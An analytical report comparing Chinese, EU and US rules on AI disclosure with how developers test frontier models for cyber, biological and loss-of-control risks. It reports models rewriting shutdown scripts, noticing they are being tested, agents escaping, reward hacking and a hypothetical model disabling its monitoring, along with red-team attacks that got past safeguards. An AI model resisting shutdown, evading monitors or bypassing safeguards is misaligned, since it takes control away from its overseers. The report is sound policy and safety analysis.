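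These positions are compatible, since someone can believe that AI may escape control and also suspect three American companies of trying to write the rules for everyone else. But they show that the debate about loss of control has become a debate about who should help write those rules.

The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, used the July intrusion at Hugging Face in a similar way. In Sinocism's translation, the ministry warned readers that an escaped AI might target their phones and computers next. It also stressed that mainstream American models could not handle the malicious code. Hugging Face had in fact turned to a Chinese open-weight model for its investigation, so the ministry's warning was also good publicity for Chinese AI.

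The different interpretations also lead to different expectations about policy.

| If leaders mainly want to... | One would expect | Observed by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent AI systems from escaping control | Compulsory tests and limits on Chinese developers | Agent guidelines and a mandatory agent standard in preparation |
| Gain influence abroad | General promises to foreign audiences and criticism of US companies | Both, but Xi also raised the risk in private |
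| Preserve human judgement | Rules on who makes decisions, and public education | Agent guidelines that reserve final decisions for users |
| Protect Chinese technology | Limits on what foreigners can obtain | New AI export controls in October |

Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China made the most specific prediction in DigiChina's forum. She expected more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what companies may release, but no immediate retreat from open-source AI. The last part has held up so far. Concordia AI concluded in October that the new export controls were "not the end of open weight". Arcesati had warned that such controls might come from fear of leaking know-how rather than concern about alignment. A rule about foreign access fits the fear of leaks better, since it doesn't address how a model behaves inside China.

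Before the speech, China had made modest progress on emergency response, one of Xi's remedies. A Chinese standards body issued guidelines on AI emergencies in 2025, but they refer only briefly to frontier risks, according to AI Safety in China. The state has shown that it can make developers hold products back. In 2023, companies delayed their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI, though the delay is not evidence that officials feared AI escaping human control.

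Chinese leaders' concern is most plausibly both sincere and useful to them. Xi's private warning and the CAC's attention to actual incidents are hard to explain as diplomacy alone, while the complaints about American policy show that officials also see an advantage in raising the subject. The two motives can reinforce each other, because a country that wants to sell AI abroad has a commercial reason to keep it under control.

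Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed giving the State Council the legal power to suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI technologies, under strict conditions. Adopting this proposal would be a harder test of the government's commitment, because a government interested only in its image would gain little from such a law, and using it would mean stopping a Chinese company during a race with the United States.

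## What must developers disclose or explain under Chinese and Western law?

In China, companies' legal duties to disclose come from a series of narrow rules that the CAC and other ministries have issued since 2021, each for one kind of product or service. A new chatbot usually has to comply with several of them at once. Xi's warnings and TC260's frameworks do not legally require companies to disclose anything.

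### From video feeds to chatbots

The series began with rules for recommendation algorithms. Four government bodies issued them on 31 December 2021, and they took effect on 1 March 2022, according to China Law & Practice's *Provisions for the Administration of Algorithmic Recommendations in Internet Information Services* (2022). Providers must tell users that they use such algorithms and publish the algorithms' purpose, basic principles and main workings. Users can switch the recommendations off. A Chinese commentary, *算法推荐终于可关闭* ("Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Switched Off"), welcomed this as a world first. If an algorithm has a major effect on a user's rights, the provider must give that user an explanation. The word "explainability" (可解释性) appears only in a clause that encourages, but does not require, providers to make their ranking rules more transparent and explainable.

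Providers of services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" must also file their algorithms with the CAC within ten working days of launch. They submit the type of algorithm, its field of use, their own assessment of it and the text they propose to publish. Asia Growth Partners' *algorithmic recommendation provisions* notes that China's later AI rules reuse the same criterion. The criterion concerns a service's possible influence on the public rather than its model's capabilities, so it covers a weak chatbot with a large audience but not a far more capable model that stays inside the laboratory.

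The rejected loan applicant could instead use the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, which lets her demand an explanation of an automated decision that significantly affects her and reject the decision if a machine made it alone. The Austrian customer relied on a similar right in EU data protection law, and American credit law has long required lenders to give their main reasons for a refusal. Colorado has drafted rules that would require employers to explain AI-driven hiring and dismissal decisions in detail, according to Baker Botts' *AI Legal Watch* (2026). Chinese and Western law are therefore fairly similar in the explanations they require for the people affected, but none of these laws requires a bank to understand how its neural network works internally.

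China's rules on generative AI, available in unofficial English translation as AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, took effect in August 2023. A general clause requires providers to make their services more transparent but doesn't define the word. Providers must disclose more to the state than to the public. They have to publish who their service is for and what people can use it for. If officials inspect them, they must also explain the sources, size and types of their training data, the rules for labelling it, and how the algorithm works. The officials must keep trade secrets confidential.

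A service that could influence public opinion also needs a security assessment and a filing. *外资企业大模型落地中国*, by the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), describes the two routes now used in practice. A company with its own model files it with the CAC. A company whose app connects to a model someone else has filed completes a simpler registration with the local office, and the app must then display the model's name and its filing or registration number. A company that uses a model only internally needs neither a filing nor a registration. Lawyers disagree about whether a service sold only to businesses counts as one offered to the public.

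### What the national standard measures

A national standard, translated by CSET as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), sets out what the security assessment should cover. It took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard is formally only recommended, but its drafters wrote it to support filing, so a company that ignores it risks not getting its product approved. CSET's translators doubt that officials can enforce the stricter parts because Chinese companies release new models so quickly.

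The standard specifies what "transparency" requires. A chatbot's provider must tell the public which people, situations and uses the service suits, and should say which foundation model it runs on. Users must be able to find the service's limitations, a summary of its models and algorithms, and what personal information it collects and why. These provisions don't require the provider to publish test results.

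The tests cover 31 risks. Eight relate to "socialist core values", nine to discrimination, five to commercial violations and seven to the rights of other people. The other two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. Biological weapons and models that deceive their developers are not listed, although a catch-all covers any other content that the law prohibits.

A model passes only if at least 90% of its sampled answers are free of all 31 risks. A pass rate like this makes sense for insults or false rumours, where each bad answer does limited harm. It is unsuitable for catastrophic risks, because a model that gave a working recipe for a nerve agent in one answer out of a hundred would easily meet it.

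### Labels, agents and the Cybersecurity Law

Chinese and Western duties match most clearly on labelling. Since 1 September 2025, Chinese providers have had to mark AI-generated content with a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* ("Key Developments in China's AI Governance in 2025"). The EU's AI Act similarly requires machine-readable marks, and Baker Botts reports that its transparency duties for chatbots and generated content are now in force. California requires providers of systems with more than a million monthly users to put hidden marks in images, audio and video, and to offer a free tool for detecting them. These rules reflect a shared worry about forgery, but the labels don't show whether an AI system is safe.

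Under China's May 2026 policy on agents, users should also know about the decisions an agent makes by itself, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. Rules on AI services that imitate human companions took effect in July.

The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, ranks above all these rules. Under its new Article 20, the state will support AI research, improve ethical guidelines, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety oversight. But the article is in a chapter about what the state should promote, and AI Safety in China found no new binding duty for developers in it.

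### The AI law that has not arrived

In 2023, the Chinese government announced plans for a national AI law, according to the 2024 talk *AI Policy in China*. Two groups of legal scholars soon wrote their own drafts. Zhou Hui led the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences draft, which DigiChina published in English. The other, Zhang and Yang's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, translated by CSET, specifies when developers, providers or users are liable for misuse. Both drafts contain provisions on frontier safety.

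Neither draft became law, and later official plans used vaguer wording about AI legislation. Zhang Linghan, who led the second draft, denies that the effort has stalled. In essays summarised in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*, Zhang argues that AI requires changes to many laws, such as the road traffic safety law, rather than a rush to pass a single statute.

The government's signals in 2026 fit both interpretations. In its plan for the year, published in May, the State Council promises to accelerate "comprehensive legislation" on AI, but the 14 drafts it lists for submission to the legislature do not include an AI law, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said in July that it would speed up the AI law, Sina Finance reported. Wang Ruomeng,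 an official at the commission, made a similar promise on 3 November, but Caixin (2026), in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法*, noted that China still had no national AI law. Scholars at Zhejiang University had released another draft in October.

A comprehensive law could give existing duties more force. Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Calls For Effective Legislation* recommends moving the rules on algorithm registration, transparency and security assessment into higher-level legislation "when appropriate". A comprehensive law could also fill the gap for frontier models. Writing in *Science*, Zhou, Zhang and several industry experts defend China's practice of exempting research and open-source releases, but want Chinese developers to be "more transparent and evidence-based" about the safety of frontier systems.

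### The EU's Act and its code

The EU regulates the model as well as the service. Under the AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation ready for the EU's AI Office, give information to companies that build on the model, and publish a summary of its training content. Developers have further duties if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 calculations. In *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, the lawyer Stijn Huijts lists these further duties as model evaluation, adversarial testing, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity. The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later.

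A company that signs the code of practice sends the AI Office its safety framework and a report on the risks of each new model by the time of release. It must often also let independent evaluators test the model. The public is entitled only to summaries of these documents, and only where they are needed to assess or reduce the risks. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign still has to show the AI Office that it meets the Act's requirements.

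Huijts also points out that the Act generally doesn't cover internal research models or testing before a model goes on the market. A case like the Gemini model that broke into three companies during a test could therefore fall outside it. China's rules on generative AI have much the same gap, because they exempt models that aren't offered to the public.

### California, New York and the threat of pre-emption

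California's SB 53 fills part of that gap. The law, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They may remove trade secrets and security details but must describe what they removed and why.

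They must also send California's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. They must report serious incidents to that office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Reportable incidents include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls and this makes a catastrophe materially more likely, unless it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. Few other laws anywhere require developers to report a model's deception as an incident in itself.

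New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, while Connecticut's narrower law covers internal risk reporting and whistleblowers, as the lawyer Jonathan Tam explains in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

Congress could still override all of these state laws. President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. By October 2026 Congress had passed no federal AI law, according to UA.News' *Anthropic向美国立法者散发人工智能法案草案*. The proposals before it include the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, which would require transparency, independent evaluation and incident reporting, and the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require certain developers to be able to shut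 their systems down, as Benedetto and Lewis (2026) describe in *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws*.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would replace state laws, including California's. It would require developers to publish their test results and admit independent evaluators, who would have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Department. The department could then ask a court to block the model, but no agency could block it without a court order, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *Anthropic向美议员推介自拟AI安全法案草案*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Replacing state laws could therefore increase or reduce disclosure to Americans, depending on which text Congress adopts.

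### One chatbot in three cities

Suppose a large Chinese company trains a chatbot model, keeps its weights private and offers the same model in Shanghai, Paris and San Francisco. The model is above the EU's and California's thresholds, and the company has signed the EU's code. (An American company would find Shanghai much harder. Jincheng Tongda & Neal consider it impractical to serve the Chinese public directly from a foreign model. Mercedes-Benz, for example, uses a ByteDance model for its in-car assistant in China.)

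To launch a model in Shanghai, a company must assess it against 31 risks, file it, and wait for approval. It needs no approval in Paris or San Francisco. In Paris, it must send its risk report to the AI Office and publish a summary of its training content. In San Francisco, it must publish its safety framework and a report on the new model.

| Who learns? | Shanghai | Paris | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
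| The regulator | The safety assessment before launch; details of training data and algorithms on inspection | The safety framework and risk report; technical documentation on request; serious incidents | Critical safety incidents; summaries of risks from internal use |
| The user | Suitable uses, limitations, a summary of the model, and what personal data the service collects | That the chatbot is an AI | The model's intended uses and restrictions |
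| The public | Suitable uses, the model's name and its filing number | A summary of training content; summaries of safety documents where necessary | The safety framework and a summary of catastrophic risk assessments, with some passages removed |
| Outside researchers | No right of access | No general right, but independent evaluators often test the model and the Commission can appoint experts | No right of access, but the published report covers the role of outside evaluators |

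Users learn the most about the service in Shanghai, and the public learns the most about catastrophic risk in San Francisco. In all three cities, independent researchers depend largely on what the company or a regulator lets them see. If the company released the weights, researchers everywhere could study the model directly, whatever disclosure the law required.

The differences are greater for incident reporting. Suppose the chatbot gives 12,000 users in Shanghai an answer that officials consider a serious violation of core socialist values. Under a TC260 guide to AI emergencies described by Mondaq, the company should report this to the authorities immediately. The same answer in Paris or San Francisco would normally be lawful and require no report.

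Now suppose the model secretly disables its monitoring software while working for the company's own engineers. Nobody is hurt, but the company concludes that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased. California's law requires a report within 15 days. The EU's definition of a serious incident depends on actual harm, so the company might have nothing to report there. The Chinese guide covers harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks, but AI Safety in China found no reference in it to loss of control. Chinese deadlines are shorter, but they mostly apply to different events.

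### Political content as a safety risk

The standard's list of risks begins with incitement to subvert state power, followed soon after by harm to China's "national image". It also includes terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography, which many Western companies try to block too. The standard requires more testing for the political risks. Providers need at least 50 test questions for each risk involving core values or discrimination, compared with 20 for each of the others. They also need a library of at least 10,000 keywords covering those two groups, updated weekly.

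The standard calls for at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects that include China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". A provider therefore cannot pass simply by making its chatbot refuse to discuss politics. It has to train the model to discuss these subjects acceptably, which is a more ambitious kind of control than blocking them.

Enforcement has also focused on content. Mondaq found that local penalties in 2025 mostly concerned content management and missing filings. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign, the CAC acted against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). These figures don't show that Chinese officials enforce tests for catastrophic risks.

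Alex Colville argues for the China Media Project that this makes the Chinese and Western ideas of safety fundamentally different. Colville cites sample test questions, which one of the standard's drafting bodies helped to write, that treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power and Taiwan's democratisation as "undermining national unity". Colville also asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's work instead. Alibaba's model suggested some but added government initiatives.

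Three answers are a small sample, but they are what one would expect given the test questions. Colville reached DeepSeek's model through another company's service rather than DeepSeek's own app, which suggests that the restriction is part of the model. The user in Paris might therefore get the same answer as the one in Shanghai. Developers are not specifically required to disclose such restrictions in either the EU's summary of training content or California's report.

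More fundamentally, Colville argues that the CAC and some Western researchers disagree about the purpose of safety. These researchers count AI that helps authoritarian governments shape public opinion among the catastrophic risks, so they see what the CAC regards as a safety measure as part of the danger. Better testing would not settle this disagreement, because the two sides want the model to do different things.

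The reply is that the United States and China can work together on some dangers without settling this question. The Carnegie Endowment argued before the May 2026 summit between Trump and Xi that a model can cause catastrophic harm anywhere, whether its developer is in San Francisco or Shenzhen. Whether a chatbot can guide a novice through making a nerve agent is a technical question with the same answer in both countries. Colville partly agrees, saying that scientists and policymakers are right to seek dialogue on catastrophic risks.

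Zhang Linghan and DeepSeek's Wu Shaoqing, who are among the standard's main drafters, also put their names to the *Science* article that calls for international cooperation on "extreme AI risks". Colville finds a similar overlap between the standard's drafters and the scientists who write on international AI safety, and takes it as a sign that political security shapes the whole field in China. The overlap is at least as good evidence that the same experts can both work on censorship rules and worry about catastrophe.

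The reply is strong for biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape control, since these threaten both governments. It is much weaker for manipulation, because the two sides would first have to agree on whether state propaganda counts. A practical objection also remains, because a Chinese company with limited time before a launch will prepare for the tests that decide whether it gets approval, and those are now mainly about content.

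The CAC may be able to change this without waiting for an AI law. *AI Policy in China* suggests that if regulators became worried about biological weapons, they could ask developers to include tests for that danger in the self-assessments they already submit. Developers in China would then have a legal duty much closer to the EU's, and the same officials who check what chatbots write about political topics such as Taiwan would enforce it.

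## Do Chinese and Western developers test and report the same dangers?

Chinese companies that test whether their models could escape human control or help someone make biological weapons still do so voluntarily. Western companies did too until the EU and California wrote some of their practices into law, so it is fair to judge both groups by what they promised and what they then published.

### What the companies promised

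In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed a set of AI safety commitments organised by a state-backed industry alliance, the AIIA. Some Western analysts took this pledge as a sign of consensus. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, the companies promised to "conduct safety assessments before models and services are made public". They also promised to keep testing throughout a model's life, with red-teaming and "alignment checks". These clauses don't specify which dangers to test for or what result would stop a release, and they don't commit the companies to publishing what the tests find.

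In July 2025, five more companies signed an update overseen by the China AI Safety and Development Association. The update asks signatories to assess more closely the risks from "abuse of AI systems in frontier fields". The quoted phrase concerns people misusing AI, not AI escaping control. It could well mean weapons, though it is loose enough to cover fraud.

Three Chinese companies had already promised more than this abroad. In May 2024, Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI joined OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others in a pledge at the AI summit in Seoul. The signatories agreed to define in advance what level of risk they would not tolerate, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. They also agreed to publish safety frameworks explaining this. By December 2025, eight of the 20 signatories had not published one, including all three Chinese companies.

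### Red lines and thresholds

A frontier safety framework attaches conditions to such promises. The developer names a dangerous ability, sets a threshold for it, and commits to certain safeguards if a model crosses it. Suppose the threshold is giving a novice real help in making a dangerous virus. Testers might begin with written questions about virology, then give the model a task with several steps, and finally compare novices who can use the model with novices who have only ordinary tools. If the model crosses the threshold, the company might filter its answers, guard the weights more closely or delay the release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* says these policies also set conditions for halting development when safeguards are not good enough.

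Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. At least 12 companies had one by late 2025, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a Chinese counterpart in July 2025. It sets yellow lines as early warnings and red lines for unacceptable risk. A model crosses one of the biology red lines if it makes harmful biological agents easier to acquire and spread. It recommends that developers check for this with published benchmarks such as WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, which American research groups created. F1.5, a later update of the laboratory's tests, covers sandbagging (deliberately performing badly), dishonesty under pressure, self-replication, and fraud by groups of agents, according to the project's website, AI45Lab.

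| | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds in the 2025 texts | Cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control, among others | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; AI that does AI research by itself | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself |
| Response | More protection and oversight near a yellow line; possible limits on development or release past a red line | Stronger security and safeguards; no promise to pause since February 2026 | Stronger safeguards; a weaker promise to pause by July 2026 |
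| Whose models it covers | Nobody's in particular; it is a template for developers | Anthropic's | OpenAI's |

The thresholds are very similar. The main difference, shown in the last row, is that a Western company's framework governs its own releases, whereas the Shanghai framework advises other developers. Z.ai has since moved closer to the Western arrangement. In September 2026, it worked with Concordia AI on a framework for managing the risks of open-weight models, according to Báo Mới's *DeepSeek lo ngại nguy cơ mất kiểm soát mô hình AI*, a Vietnamese news report.

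Western companies have weakened the most demanding part of their safety commitments. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, arguing that one company gains little by stopping while others continue. An official at METR worried that without firm thresholds, the risk could rise gradually and never reach a point where anyone felt obliged to stop. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, concluded in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own. Some pledges now depend on what competitors do.

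Last Week in AI (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks after its agents escaped in July 2026. OpenAI paused because of this accident, not because a model had crossed a threshold. When it announced the pause, OpenAI also warned that its next model might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its own framework.

### What CAICT tests for

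Britain's AI Security Institute can test frontier models itself, but its Chinese counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, probably can't. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that the association mainly represents China abroad and did not seem set up to evaluate models. The industry ministry's think tank (CAICT) and a few private groups do much of the testing in China.

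CAICT's published work covers more than hallucination. It tested 15 open-weight coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, and rated two high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". Jeffrey Ding, who writes the newsletter ChinAI, had concluded that the benchmark's scope had shrunk, because the May 2025 results seemed limited to hallucination. He corrected this in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) after finding the tests of coding models.

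The detailed results are more worrying than the ratings. AI Safety in China reports that people without expertise got working attack code from the models in 32.7% of attempts, and that 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. When testers used more advanced tricks, the models refused less than 40% of the time. This is a dangerous capability test in the Western sense, since it measures what a model enables a novice to do.

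CAICT found that Chinese and foreign benchmarks use similar methods but have different priorities. Foreign ones concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones concentrate on whether models comply with Chinese laws, policies and values. For example, when CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group tested DeepSeek's R1 model, they found that 6% of its written reasoning touched on sensitive categories, which they called a "new type of content security risk". OpenAI, by contrast, had read its own model's reasoning to catch it cheating.

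CAICT invited companies to register for another round of tests in June and July 2026 and offered certificates to those assessed. Participation is voluntary, and CAICT anonymised most of its earlier results. Buyers and foreign governments therefore learn that some Chinese models are risky, but often can't tell which ones.

### Concordia AI's risk indices

Concordia AI does name the models it tests. Its monitoring platform covers 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the main Chinese companies, and tests their models on cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Each model gets a safety score and a risk index in each field. The index reflects what the model can do and how well its safeguards work, so a very capable model with good safeguards can have a lower index than a weaker model with poor ones.

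The first report covered the third quarter of 2025 and found that the highest index reached by any model had risen in every field over the previous year. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports increases of 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low in all four fields. DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen models rose early and then fell in some fields, including cyberattacks.

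In its report on the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. One likely reason is that developers have more practice with misuse. Chinese companies already train their models to refuse forbidden political requests, and much the same methods work on requests for nerve agents. Training a model to refuse requests doesn't help when it disables a shutdown script without being asked.

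On 12 August, Concordia AI reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The increase is a good reason to examine those models more closely, but it does not mean that a catastrophe has become several times more likely. An index has no natural unit, and it doesn't account for how many people want to misuse a model or what other obstacles they face. Concordia AI had launched a new version of the platform on 19 July, so some of the increase may come from changes in the tests or scoring, and it would be a mistake to compare it with the 2025 percentages.

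The indices are more useful for comparing models that were given the same tests at the same time. Even then, Concordia AI has some reason to be lenient with DeepSeek, MiniMax and Huawei, because it has formal cooperation agreements with them and depends on developers' goodwill. The agreements don't prove bias, and Concordia AI has published unflattering results about DeepSeek.

### DeepSeek before and after

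Siddiqui and colleagues studied documents from early 2024 and concluded that Chinese laboratories acknowledged tests for dangerous capabilities but had not systematically adopted them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* repeats that finding, which is therefore older than the paper's date suggests. It also cites a Concordia AI survey that found only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of any risk evaluation.

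When DeepSeek released its V3.2 model in December 2025, the accompanying document did not mention any safety tests before release, as Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* pointed out. DeepSeek had reportedly tested earlier models for self-replication and cyberattacks but had not published the results. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether it had skipped the tests for V3.2 or run them privately.

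A year later, DeepSeek paid for an outside evaluation of V4 Pro, its leading model, and agreed to have no say over the findings. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compares the model with its predecessor and with models from Z.ai, Moonshot and OpenAI.

| Danger | Results for DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Helps users find and exploit flaws, but cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself |
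| Biological weapons | Beats human baselines on some tests; may help with laboratory problems and with interpreting DNA and protein sequences |
| Chemical weapons | Knows a lot of chemistry, but less than the best models tested |
| Manipulation | Easier to spot than its predecessor's attempts; avoids harmful persuasion more than before, but less than other models |
| Loss of control | Limited ability to copy or improve itself; rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them |

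This list of five areas is nearly the same as the EU code's four systemic risks, but it separates chemical from biological weapons and leaves out radiological and nuclear ones. The resemblance is probably deliberate, since "systemic risk" is the EU's term and the EU's AI Office had invited Concordia AI to a workshop on how outside evaluators should qualify. The list does not include political content, which dominates the tests a Chinese developer must pass before launch.

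V4 Pro was less capable than the best open and closed models in all five areas, but its safeguards were weak against a determined attacker. When Concordia AI adapted its attacks to the model's defences, safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Extra guardrails restored 18 to 47 points, but only for the version that people use through a guarded service.

The shutdown result has some independent support. In October, Fangcun AI, a Beijing group with members from Tsinghua University, tested a different DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash, without funding or special access from the company. The model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent, and in 2% when testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. The drop suggests that the model was mostly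 trying to finish its task rather than to survive no matter what. If so, a clear instruction would prevent most cases, but an operator has to think to give it.

Both groups found that the models often seemed to detect that they were being tested. This could make the tests understate or overstate the danger. A model may behave better when there are signs that it is being watched, or it may treat a staged shutdown as a puzzle and do something it would not do in real use. Western evaluators have the same difficulty.

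### How common is this among Chinese developers?

The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 models (3.6%), only nine of which had results at or before launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The percentage is less damning than it looks because it includes releases from years when few models anywhere were dangerous, and SemiAnalysis gave no figure for American companies.

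It also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests that covered cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. The V4 Pro assessment covers all three, but Concordia AI published it more than three months after the model came out, too late for any alarming result to affect the release.

Tencent's timing was better, as it had two outside groups, Fangcun AI and the Israeli-American start-up Alice, review its Hy4 model before it released the weights in November. Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación* describes outside reviews as increasingly common among Chinese laboratories.

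There is less evidence about ByteDance. Concordia AI's October newsletter reported that the company had set up a new safety department. This shows that ByteDance is spending money on safety, but not what the department tests or whether it can delay a product. The newsletter also described DeepSeek's work on reward hacking by agents, a problem that OpenAI and Google also study.

Staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and Tencent also contributed to stronger recommendations in the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026). For risks that are widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before release, with thresholds set in advance. This is the central idea of a frontier safety framework. The document does not represent any company's position, so none of them has promised to follow it.

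Several leading Chinese developers have now run or commissioned these tests, not just acknowledged them, so Siddiqui and colleagues' description needs updating. Their phrase "not systematically adopted" still fits, because the tests differ from company to company and often appear after release, if at all.

### Holding back a model

A company's release decisions are better evidence of its fears than its pledges are, because delays cost money. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 through its own services on 14 August 2026 but withheld the weights for about two weeks of further safety evaluation and work to make the model harder to abuse. The model's cyberattack capabilities had grown faster than the company expected, according to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's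 Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights.

Z.ai added filters for risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. It then released the weights on schedule. The licence requires some large companies that offer the model as a service to pass a security review by Z.ai, according to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026). This requirement is unlikely to stop criminals who download the model.

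Anthropic then tested how much protection the two weeks had added. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards, and that Anthropic's researchers could alter the weights so that the model refused less but kept most of its abilities. With 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 of computing, a smaller version of the model combined two known flaws into a working attack. Anthropic sells a competing closed model and has an interest in making open ones look dangerous, but its figures are specific enough for others to check.

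Developers in China and the US, along with a US government agency, have converged on the third level by measuring the same danger with the same test. The test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets in turning a software flaw into an attack. Z.ai reported a score of 54.4% for GLM-5.3, up from 24.4% for the previous version. Anthropic counted only complete attacks and found that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for its own Claude Mythos Preview. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave Moonshot's Kimi K3 a score of 32%. The percentages seem far apart partly because some scores include partial progress toward an attack.

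Anthropic and Z.ai responded to the danger differently. Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to invited organisations that work on securing important software. It gave the public Fable 5, which has the same weights but more filters to block dangerous requests, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). Anthropic can do this because users never receive the weights. Z.ai's policy is to publish its weights, so it could only delay their release.

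Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July with less protection. Forkast reports that CAISI's evaluation found K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, and that it completed a full attack in one of ten attempts. By late October, Moonshot had restricted Kimi's use for cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI. This suggests that the company took the danger seriously, but the new limits cannot affect copies of K3 that people downloaded in the summer.

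### Do Western laboratories keep their own promises?

Western laboratories publish more, but it is often hard to tell whether they have done what they promised. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded 12 developers' frameworks against established practice in risk management. The median score was about 18%, and a company that adopted every good practice found in any of the 12 would have scored 54%. Many commitments were too vague for a reader to predict what the company would do or to check afterwards whether it had done it. The scores were low partly because the field is young and was compared with industries that have managed risk for decades.

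Google's delayed report on Gemini 2.5 Pro and its silence about the May 2026 break-ins show that late disclosure is a problem in the West as well as in China. The Future of Life Institute's index also found some of the same shortcomings in Chinese and Western companies. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, relying mostly on public information. Four companies did not answer the institute's survey: Alibaba and DeepSeek from China, xAI from the United States and Mistral from France, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). No company got more than a C- for its plans to prevent AI from escaping human control. The institute has long campaigned for drastic action on this risk, and its reviewers may have been stricter than others would be.

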